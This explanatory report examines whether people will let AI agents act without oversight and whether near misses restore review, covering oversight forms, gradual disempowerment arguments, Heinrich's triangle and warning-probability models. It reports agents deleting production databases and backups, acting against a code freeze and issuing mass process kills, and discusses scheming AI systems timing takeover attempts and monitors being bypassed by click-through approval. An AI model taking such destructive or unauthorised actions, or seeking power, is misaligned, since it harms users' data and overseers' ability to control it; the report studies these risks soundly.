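# Will people hand AI systems autonomy without oversight, and do near misses lead them to correct course?

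## What counts as delegation, oversight and a near miss

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. People now give agents some of the work they used to do themselves, and not everyone still checks every step. Opinions differ on how much less users will check as agents do more, and on whether a near miss leads users to resume checking.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete an old test database. The agent finds a password that opens both the test database and the live one, where a shop keeps its customers' orders. It confuses the two and issues a command that would erase the live data. Something blocks the command just before it runs, and the developer gets a warning instead of an outage.

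Real cases come close. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes a long session in which the company's coding agent tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs). The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A second AI model, which checks the agent's commands, flagged them before they ran. This account comes from a company promoting the feature that flagged the commands.

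In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how a Claude Code agent wiped the live systems of a course platform, DataTalks.Club, in February 2026. It also deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic backups. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that it could safely delete. Amazon's cloud support staff helped restore the data, which took about 24 hours.

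Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person used to handle. The developer's request in the invented case is an example. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person directing or approving it. It can grow while the delegated task stays the same, such as when the developer turns off the prompts that used to interrupt each command.

People can also delegate more than they mean to. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate, the task it was given, from its effective authority, everything it could do with the passwords, tools and network access within reach. The developer's mandate covered one test database, but the agent's effective authority covered the whole shop. Such authority can build up through small grants. In a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), a developer described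 giving coding agents "more and more permissions and freedom" to see how productive they could get. The developer had withheld access to the bank account but had let one agent into the live cloud systems, where it wiped a database password and locked the network.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public reports of agent failures and grades the systems by autonomy. Among its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those about copilots that wait for approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. As Kumar and colleagues point out, this gap is weak evidence that autonomy causes harm. Most of the copilot records come from researchers demonstrating a weakness, which rarely hurts anyone.

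### Forms of oversight

Oversight is the ability to see what a system does and to stop, correct or reverse it in time. Acting in time is the difficult part. For example, a log that reveals a data deletion only an hour later is of little use unless somebody has a backup.

A person can approve each action before it happens. The agent pauses and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow the next action, and nothing runs until the person answers. If a deletion takes one second and can't be undone, any later check is too late. However, work stops at every prompt.

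In a lighter form of oversight, a person watches the agent work and interrupts it if something goes wrong. This works when trouble builds slowly enough for the person to notice and react. A developer might see the agent open the wrong configuration file and halt it several steps before it deletes any data. If the agent deletes the data two seconds after opening the file, the developer won't have time to stop it.

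Auditing an agent's actions afterwards depends on having good records and being able to reverse the actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the tool lets the agent edit files inside the project folder with no check at the time, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes later. That is sensible for text files, but relying on later review would have been a terrible choice for Grigorev, whose backups were lost along with the database.

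People mix these forms. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves the agent alone for much of the work but goes back to verifying each action by hand once a session touches live infrastructure. So a fall in the number of approvals does not necessarily mean less oversight. That depends on what replaced the approvals and whether anyone could undo the actions that now go through without approval.

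### What "without oversight" can mean

The plainest meaning is that no check exists. Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security firm, describe three developers on one team who had turned off approval for each command because the prompts slowed them down. Their agents could also reach live databases. Two of the agents went on to issue commands that deleted tables in those databases. The tables turned out to be scratch copies that the developers had meant to rebuild, and the company lost nothing, but no gate stood between the command and its effect. (The firm has not released the records behind this story, and its authors offer it as an illustration, with no claim about how common such setups are.)

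An approval step can also exist without working as a check. *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, published by Rootly, which sells software for handling outages, recounts that a person approved the destructive command in Grigorev's case after a series of small choices that each seemed reasonable. Salomon and colleagues call badly placed approvals "click-through theater". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a check has become this ineffective, because a person who approves nearly everything may be paying no attention or may be carefully reviewing requests that are nearly all harmless. The difference is how often the person rejects dangerous requests.

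The remaining possibility is an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Some coding tools now include one. Anthropic's version reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

For someone worried about lost databases, an automated reviewer counts as oversight if it catches the deletions. For someone worried that people will lose control of AI systems altogether, using the reviewer is a further act of delegation, and what matters is whether a person can still inspect and overrule it. A forecast that people will give agents autonomy "without oversight" may therefore be true under one definition of oversight and false under the other.

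### Near misses, warning shots and corrective responses

A near miss is an event that could have led to a specified, much worse outcome but did not. "Could have" is the hard part to define. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop on industrial accidents, requires an almost complete progression of events, in which one further event would have produced the accident. Gnoni and Saleh's *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (2017) defines a near miss as an accident sequence that stopped close to its end. In their terms, a sequence that stopped earlier is a precursor, and a fault that lies dormant until something triggers it is an accident pathogen.

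The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss more loosely, as an event that could have caused a loss under different conditions or in a different environment. Almost any mishap fits that definition, since conditions can always differ. The blocked deletion meets even the strict definition, because only the block prevented a full accident. The case of the scratch tables is harder to classify. The agents did what the developers wanted, so arguably nothing went wrong. But no control in the system could distinguish a scratch table from a critical one, and that weakness looks much more like a pathogen than a near miss.

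The definition also requires somebody to name the worse outcome. American nuclear regulators name core damage, defining a precursor, in the wording that Gnoni and Saleh quote, as an event or condition that could result in core damage when combined with further failures. The same event can be an accident or a near miss, depending on the outcome named. Grigorev's lost day was an accident if the outcome to avoid was an outage, and a near miss if it was the permanent loss of the students' work, which only a hidden copy in Amazon's systems prevented.

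The same distinction applies to financial losses. Suppose a faulty trading program loses several million dollars of its owner's money before anyone shuts it down. This is an accident for the owner. It is also a near miss for a market collapse only if a few plausible further steps would have led to one, for example because other firms' programs had begun to sell as the price fell. Anyone who calls an event a near miss for a catastrophe should be able to list the missing steps.

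Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, limits "incident" to events that led to actual harm and classifies near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "harm or near harm", according to a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The wider definition better suits a question about warnings, so this report uses "incident" to mean an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

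A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger and might prompt action. It has to be visible to people who could act, whereas a near miss can go unnoticed. A warning shot does not have to come close to the disaster it points to. In July 2025, Fortune reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes (Nolan, 2025). Nobody's life was at risk, but the agent had acted against explicit instructions, and a reader could easily imagine the same behaviour in a system that controlled something more important.

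A corrective response is a lasting change, made because of an incident, that lowers the chance of a worse one. An apology or a week of extra care does not qualify. Salomon and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a team writes an alert for the exact command that caused the trouble, closes the case, and leaves the agent with the same passwords and access. For the scratch-table case, they propose making access to live data read-only by default and requiring separate authorisation before any change to the tables. Grigorev now keeps backups outside the database, where the tool that deleted it cannot reach them. His agent may be just as autonomous as before, but he is better able to reverse what it does, which is part of oversight.

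### Two questions

The dispute involves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether AI agents' autonomy grows faster than oversight, so that they do more and more that nobody could stop or reverse in time. The second is whether near misses reliably reverse that trend.

| | Near misses reliably restore oversight | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy outruns oversight** | Control slips, a scare follows, people tighten up | Control slips and nothing brings it back |
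| **Oversight keeps pace** | Control holds, and a scare would repair any lapse | Control holds for other reasons, such as law or cost; a lapse would last |

Correcting course "reliably" means more than making a number of good recoveries. Gnoni and Saleh describe how hazardous industries try to process near misses in six steps. People notice and report the event, select it for study, find its cause, make a change, share the lesson, and later check that the change has held. A failure at any step can waste the warning. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six succeed only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

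Whether 53% is good enough depends on how many near misses come before the disaster. If there is only one, the chance that it leads to no correction is 47%. If there are five, and one correction is enough to avert the disaster, the chance that none leads to a correction is about 2%. These numbers are invented to show where the disagreement is. The 2% assumes that each near miss has the same independent chance of leading to a correction, but an organisation that has ignored four is unlikely to act on the fifth. The correction also has to fix the underlying cause, spread beyond the people who experienced the near miss, and arrive before agents move on to work where the next failure would be larger.

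All of this is hard to test because near misses that end well tend to leave no trace. Kumar and colleagues collected 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them involved real harm. The true share is probably lower, since harmless failures seldom become public. Older industries have longer records, but the evidence from them is mixed. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that people ignored the precursors of some catastrophes, but in other cases recognised them and "may" have avoided disaster as a result. The "may" is unavoidable because nobody can observe an accident that did not happen.

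Some people expect humans to keep delegating to AI systems, one sensible step at a time, until nobody controls the result. Others expect small failures to come before large ones and frighten people into restoring oversight while they still can. A third group expects the warnings to come but doubts that anyone will heed them, partly because of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.

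## The case that step-by-step delegation ends in loss of control

If this argument is right, people can permanently lose control of AI systems even if no one makes a reckless choice.

### From better decisions to lost control

The shortest version of the argument is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), a wiki page whose main author is Katja Grace. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) It has five steps:

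1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems also take decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good enough to manipulate the situation.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.
5. A future that people don't control turns out badly by human standards.

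"Better" can also mean cheaper or faster. People may still delegate decisions to an agent that chooses slightly worse than a person if it costs a hundredth as much.

AI Impacts also gives the main objection, which is that people already own software that far outperforms them at particular tasks, and it has not generally disempowered them. A driver who lets a navigation app pick the route still chooses the destination. Step 4 moves from "most decisions" to "control", but someone can keep control while making very few decisions. The owner of a company may delegate nearly everything and remain in charge, as long as she can judge the manager's work and dismiss him.

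Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why AI may differ from earlier software. Past machines automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly both choose the sum and do it, so people may run out of higher-level tasks to move to. This is a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and if it is wrong, the argument fails at step 1.

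Kulveit and colleagues' larger contribution is a reason to believe step 5. They argue that economies, states and cultures mostly deliver what people want, partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. In the figures they cite, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century around 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money by doing other useful work. If AI systems do the useful work, most of the money stops going to workers, and institutions lose much of their reason to look after them.

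Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. In its milder form, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In the harsher form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford the basics. Neither form requires an AI system to disobey anyone. An agent that faithfully follows its owner's instruction to cut labour costs contributes to the process, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

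In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how delegation could gradually lead to loss of control, a process they call "erosion of control". AI systems begin with emails and paperwork, go on to run projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains too complex for any person to follow. The paper separates this process from two sudden routes to the same end: someone deliberately releasing a dangerous agent, and automated AI research outrunning its safeguards. In the gradual process, people hand over authority themselves through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, so the argument no longer needs step 3, the one about manipulation.

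### Why review gets harder to keep

In both accounts, competition pushes people to give up oversight. One freight broker might let its AI agents quote prices and book lorries at once, while another has a person approve every booking, which takes twenty minutes. If the quotes are about equally good, customers go to the faster broker, and the slower one drops the approval step or shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can't compete at all. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that removed AI from its defences would likewise leave its forces outmatched. Neither group measures how large the disadvantage is. It is probably large in freight quotes and small in work where customers already wait days for an answer.

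Machine speed makes full review impractical. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one, an hour of the agent's work takes nearly 17 hours to review. A reviewer can keep up by checking a sample, or only the riskiest actions, but Kulveit and colleagues also expect the work to become too complex for people to oversee closely. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares people who train AI systems much smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can hold interviews and ask for references, but an applicant who merely seems trustworthy may do well in both.

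One response is to keep only the important decisions for people. In his 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested building AI systems that ask for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The system would have to make sure that the person understood the reasons, benefits and drawbacks, rather than just clicking "OK", and it might have to teach the background first and then set a quiz. This would improve on the click-through approvals that Salomon and colleagues describe, but it would also be much slower, and Schulman expected "a lot of pressure to get rid of this" for that reason.

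People able to review the work may also become scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline can start before AI can do the work, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Suppose an accounting firm gives its agents the routine reconciliations on which junior staff used to learn. Its senior partners can still spot a bad set of books, but fifteen years later they have retired, nobody at the firm has their experience, and the shortage gives the firm another reason to rely on agents.

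Dependence also makes AI systems harder to shut off. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous disruption. If a hospital could no longer admit patients without its scheduling agents, its managers could still turn the agents off, but they would hesitate to do so over anything short of a disaster. Their ability to turn the agents off would then provide no real oversight.

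The claim that control is lost permanently depends heavily on these last two mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the process into four stages, each of which needs its own evidence: AI systems gain authority over important decisions, people's real influence shrinks, people lose the means of regaining it, and the loss becomes permanent. They point out that delegation alone does not make the loss permanent, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

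Sienicki and Sienicki are similarly careful about the idea that AI is advancing faster than society's control over it. They write the gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the AI capabilities that matter and C_control is society's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt AI systems. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster, but existing safeguards may still be more than sufficient, and a gap that stays constant may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula can't show how close anyone is to losing control.

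### When checking stops paying

A simple calculation shows how a careful person can end up reviewing nothing. The example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. An agent pays a company's invoices, and its user can check each payment before it goes out. Let q be the share of payments with an error, L the user's loss from an error, d the share of errors that a check catches, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays for the user when

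d × q × L > c

Suppose a user checks the payments an AI agent makes. Each check takes $2 worth of time and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the user $1,000. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, a check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $8, so the user should keep checking. If an upgrade then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, a check saves only $0.80 on average and still costs $2, so it is sensible for the user to stop. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.25%, or one payment in 400.

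Suppose each error also costs other people $50,000, perhaps because it exposes suppliers' bank details to thieves. The user doesn't count this cost. For society, a check at the 0.1% error rate saves about $40 and costs $2, and checking remains worthwhile until the agent errs only about once in 20,000 payments. When the error rate is between one in 400 and one in 20,000, the user therefore gains by no longer checking, even though society loses.

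If users of such agents together make a million payments a year at the 0.1% rate, they save $2 million by not checking and lose $0.8 million to errors they would have caught. They end up $1.2 million better off, while other people lose $40 million.

Each of the pressures on review changes q, d or c in a way that makes a user more likely to stop checking. Better agents lower q, which is good in itself. Fading skills and more complex work lower d. Competition raises c, because the delay from a check loses business, in addition to the reviewer's time.

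Users also have to estimate q, which they learn mainly by checking. An agent with an error rate of 0.25%, the break-even point, has a 37% chance of making 400 payments without a mistake. A user who stops checking after such a run may be overrating the agent, and will learn of later errors only after they do damage.

The example makes review look like an all-or-nothing choice, which favours the argument. A real user could check only payments above $10,000, or have an automated reviewer check everything for a few cents. The formula gives a reason to stop checking, but only data on how people supervise agents can show how many do.

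### How 272 experts rated the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which they define to cover people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, from September to November 2025, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. For loss of agency, 127 of the 272 claimed expertise.

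Loss of agency was not among the top five risks for severity, which included dangerous capabilities and false information and had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. It also missed the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them. But the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, even if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

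The experts' comments show that they had different harms in mind. One gave catastrophe a 10% chance under current practice and 5% with precautions, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another wrote about people who use AI for emotional support, and about suicides linked to it. A third feared that society would come to depend so completely on millions of interacting agents that nobody could turn them off to find out what was wrong.

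The modest ranking is only weak evidence against the argument. The scale measured harms such as deaths, financial losses and breaches of privacy, so a rich and peaceful society that had lost control of its future might score low on most of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find severe harm easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for a slow process to play out. But the 5% may be too high, because experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled generalist forecasters do.

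The panel rated "competitive dynamics", meaning races between AI developers or states, among the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe under current practice. The estimate fell to about 7% with precautions, one of the largest drops in the study, though part of the drop may reflect the high starting point. Still, the experts seem to think people can weaken competitive pressure if they try, at least among developers.

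### Whether liability, insurance or angry customers restore review

The argument's weakest premise is that people who stop checking their agents never bear the harm those agents do. In the invoice example, the user ignores a $50,000 loss because somebody else bears it. But courts can make the user pay for it, insurers can charge more to cover unchecked payments, and suppliers who have lost money can stop selling to the user.

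Very little of the loss has to come back. If the user expects to pay a share s of other people's losses, checking pays when

d × q × (L + s × $50,000) > c

At an error rate of 0.1%, a user would go back to checking if they expected to pay for more than 3% of such losses (s > 3%).

Some of this pressure already exists. The Delphi panel rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the risks, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to developers' exposure to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulators. Political pressure can also keep people involved. Schulman notes that New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them, though he meant this as a warning that regulators might stop AI systems from doing useful work. If a law requires every freight broker to keep the approval step, none of them loses customers by keeping it. Failures may also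 frighten users into checking again.

The simplest reply is that these channels barely work for AI yet. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's own summary, other dangerous industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that tolerates little risk, while the equivalents for AI are "nascent or absent". A developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while everyone else shares the benefit. Saeri and colleagues add that when many parties share responsibility, in practice none of them may take it. AI governance is still at an early stage, though, and legislatures can pass new laws.

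A stronger reply is that liability may come too late to bring back human review. Suppose the agent's work becomes so complex that a check catches only 20% of errors and costs $50, including the delay. At the 0.1% error rate, a check then prevents about $10 of damage, counting everyone's losses, so even a user who has to pay for all the damage has no reason to check. Few companies would still use an agent just to pay invoices, because errors would cost them an average of $51 per payment. But a user whose agent is worth more than that will keep it and pay for the damage without having anyone review its work.

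Liability also gives a firm little reason to guard against damage beyond what would bankrupt it. A firm with $5 million in assets, for example, can't pay for a $1 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the limit of the policy.

The milder form of gradual disempowerment may not lead to any legal claims. Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the loss of influence. Unlike a supplier whose bank details leak, a population whose preferences count for slightly less each year has no particular injury to sue over and no obvious company to boycott.

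They also argue that even if people noticed and tried to coordinate to stop it, their means of responding would be weakening at the same time. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Unions would lose their leverage once AI systems could do their members' work, so the subway conductors' tactic might not be available for much longer.

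This reply applies only once AI has replaced a great deal of human work. Until then, governments still need taxpayers and companies still need staff and customers, so people have the leverage to demand liability rules, insurance requirements or mandatory review. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that leverage could disappear, but they do not show that people will fail to use it first. One Delphi expert thought that all the leverage for avoiding the worst outcomes might lie within the next five years, and expected people to neglect the problem during that time.

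## The case that near misses come first and lead to correction

Most accidents are small. A worker who slips on an oily floor usually gets up unhurt, and a manager who hears about enough slips can have the leak fixed before someone is badly hurt. Many people who expect humans to keep control of AI systems reason the same way. They expect agents to do a lot of minor damage before any does irreversible damage, and they expect whoever bears the minor damage to restore some oversight.

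### Heinrich's triangle

This reasoning goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents for an American insurance company. He looked at what he called non-injury accidents, unintended events that damage property and might have hurt someone but didn't. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody.

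Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The triangle implies that minor events greatly outnumber major ones and that both have similar causes. Minor events are useful as warnings only if the causes are similar. Office workers get thousands of paper cuts for every electrocution, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent electrocutions, because they have different causes.

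Both claims have critics. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, safety consultant Erickson objects that Heinrich relied on accident reports written by supervisors and did not look for underlying causes. Nobody can recheck his ratio because the original data are not available. Yorio and Moore (2018) review the later research in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* and find it divided. Several studies found a triangle of some kind, but one in healthcare found no fixed ratio. Some researchers traced minor and severe accidents to the same causes, and others to different ones. Manuele argued that deaths often happen without any earlier event that could have served as a warning.

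Yorio and Moore then tested the triangle using records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines that had more incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. Each extra permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each extra reported event that injured nobody, such as a roof fall or a fire, raised the odds by 8%. Because large mines have more incidents of every kind, Yorio and Moore also adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident. After that adjustment, a disabling injury raised the odds by 37% and an event that injured nobody raised them by 2%. Lesser injuries no longer had a detectable effect.

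The shape of the triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted the injuries. Under the official categories, injuries with no lost working days predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with lost days, the opposite of what the triangle implies. When they grouped the mines by total working days lost or restricted, the odds of a death the next year rose with the number of days. Compared with mines that had no such days, the odds were 1.75 times as high in mines with 17 to 100 days and 2.7 times as high in mines with more than 100.

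The raw counts don't look like Heinrich's either. The mines reported about 100,000 injuries that cost working days and only 22,000 events that injured nobody, presumably because the law requires them to report events without injuries only if they are of certain serious kinds. Any ratio for AI agents will also depend on which events are counted. If the count includes every misspelled email, minor errors will far outnumber serious ones, and most of them will be unrelated to failures such as deleted databases.

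So minor events are somewhat predictive of deaths, but the study does not settle whether mines prevented deaths by acting on that information. Mines with many near misses were slightly more dangerous the following year, though they should have been safer if every near miss had led to a thorough repair. But this could be because dangerous mines have more accidents of every kind.

### Why AI failures might start small

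The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about AI most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the product loses out to a less safe competitor. But they think engineers have many options between that and no oversight. A company can monitor an agent and call in a person when something unusual happens, give it only the access its task requires, or make its actions reversible.

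Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do these things mostly out of self-interest, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Companies will always be tempted to let an AI system handle a larger task from start to finish. This makes the system harder to understand and control, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting risks "will act as a natural check against ceding too much control".

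The check works because companies try a system on unimportant tasks before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might steal them. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put that robot in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor call this process "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

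A less reassuring real example from Narayanan and Kapoor is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why users adopt complex AI slowly where mistakes are serious. But the early trials didn't reveal the fault, and people discovered it only when the tool was in use on real patients.

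Programmers have also been less patient than this account suggests. The three developers whom Salomon and colleagues describe turned off their approval prompts while their agents could reach live databases. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but that the speed of adoption should be watched because regulators might otherwise act too late. They left military AI out of their analysis, and they conceded that a company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device might do catastrophic damage before the market could punish it.

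Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that when AI systems turn out to have the wrong aims, their makers and customers "mostly pay the price". Both therefore have good reason to keep monitoring the systems and to test them in unusual situations, especially for deception. He thinks the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a company's owners. These are bad for the people involved but don't usually threaten everyone else.

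Where outsiders bear most of the loss, as in the invoice example, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. His view of when to act follows from his view of motives. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people should usually leave problems alone "until they show themselves in a substantial form". According to AI Impacts' summary, he expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late.

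Hanson has also proposed a way to make owners care about near misses that do little damage. *Foom Liability* concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. He thinks it plausible that for every such catastrophe there would be many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. The owner of a system that caused harm would owe

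D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight danger signs contributed to it. The signs include deception, self-improvement and fighting the owners for control. Lawmakers would choose M and F. If they set M at $1 million and F at 3, an owner whose system did $100,000 of damage would owe $3.3 million if one danger sign contributed and $267 million if five did. Without such a rule, an owner would owe very little for a system that nearly escaped but did minor damage.

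Even an owner with a strong motive to fix a fault has to find it first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that developers do not know what a new model can do during training, or even for some time afterwards, and that they release models without robust testing.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is much more worried than Hanson, but he states the case for correction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He points out that people can decline to use a technology they can't make safe. If engineers could not stop planes from crashing, "we'd expect to see people not flying", especially after the first accidents. A company whose cleaning robots killed customers' cats would not sell many robots. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly, in addition to cancelled orders. He also notes that drug companies race each other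 to market without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation and liability stop them.

Carlsmith concludes that people should worry less about AI systems that behave badly from the start, since few will want to use them. He worries more about a system that behaves well enough to be useful and seeks power later. If it can predict the consequences of its actions, it will also make fewer of the mistakes that would lead people to correct it.

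On internet forums about AI risk, some people argue that we would get plenty of warning even in a world full of scheming AI systems. Each system would have to guess how long it needed to prepare, and the most overconfident one would act first. Suppose 1,000 systems each need ten years, and their guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The lowest guess will typically be about three and a half years, so the first attempt will probably fail and alarm everybody. With only three systems, the lowest guess averages just over eight years, and the first system to act is much better prepared.

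This calculation treats the guesses as independent, but a thousand copies of the same model might all make the same guess. It also leaves out progress in AI, which might let a new system succeed after a few months of preparation while its less capable predecessors were still waiting. However, the warning doesn't have to come from a scheming system. If a well-meaning agent poisoned a town's water supply by mistake, the public would probably be just as frightened.

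### How many warnings people need

These arguments depend on the probability p that a hazardous event becomes a disaster and the probability r that a near miss leads people to fix the cause.

If each event has probability p of being a disaster and nobody fixes anything, an average of (1 − p)/p near misses will come before the first disaster. That is 299 near misses when p is 1/300, which is close to Heinrich's ratio, but only four when p is 1/5. The first disaster can also come much sooner than average. Even when p is 1/300, there is a 25% chance that it happens within the first 86 events.

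Now suppose that people do respond, and that a full fix removes the danger for good. Each hazardous event can then end in one of three ways:

- It is a disaster, with probability p.
- It is a near miss and people fix the cause, with probability (1 − p) × r.
- It is a near miss and they don't, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − r), and the danger continues until the next event.

Only a disaster or a fix ends the sequence. The chance that the disaster comes first is therefore its share of those two probabilities:

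p / (p + (1 − p) × r) = p / (p + r − pr)

| Chance that an event is a disaster (p) | Chance that a near miss leads to a full fix (r) | Chance that disaster comes before any fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 1/300 | 0.01 | 25% |
| 1/5 | 0.5 | 33% |

When disasters are rare among hazardous events, people can learn slowly and still probably avoid one. If p is 1/300, fixing the cause of one near miss in 16 keeps the chance of disaster at about 5%. If p is 1/5, the chance is 20% even if people learn from every near miss, because the first event may be the disaster. The optimistic argument therefore depends on p being small, since learning from near misses can't reduce the chance of disaster below p.

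The formula assumes that events are independent, that p stays constant and that a fix keeps working. All three could fail for AI agents, for example if people give them more dangerous work over time. Nobody has measured p or r for agents, and Heinrich's figures came from workplaces a century ago.

The formula also describes either a single company or an industry that shares every fix. Suppose instead that 100 companies each face a p of 1/300 and an r of 0.5, and each learns only from its own near misses. Each company has a 0.7% chance of a disaster before it fixes the problem, but the chance that at least one of the 100 has a disaster is about 49%. Carlsmith similarly argues that the more people can build AI systems that might seek power, the more likely it is that one of the builders will be careless. The other 99 companies keep their data if the disaster is a deleted database, but their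 good record won't protect them from an agent that nobody can stop.

### What happened with self-driving cars

People can't fully fix a failure unless they understand what went wrong. Macrae (2022) writes in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that one of the most critical challenges in managing the risk is making sure people can rigorously analyse such failures. Self-driving cars are a good place to look for this kind of learning because they have driven on public roads for years and their crashes are hard to hide.

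Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies developing self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise moved faster and had worse results. Uber was notoriously lax about safety, and Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Cruise and Uber have left the business. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause these failures, though it is hard to rule out other reasons with only four companies.

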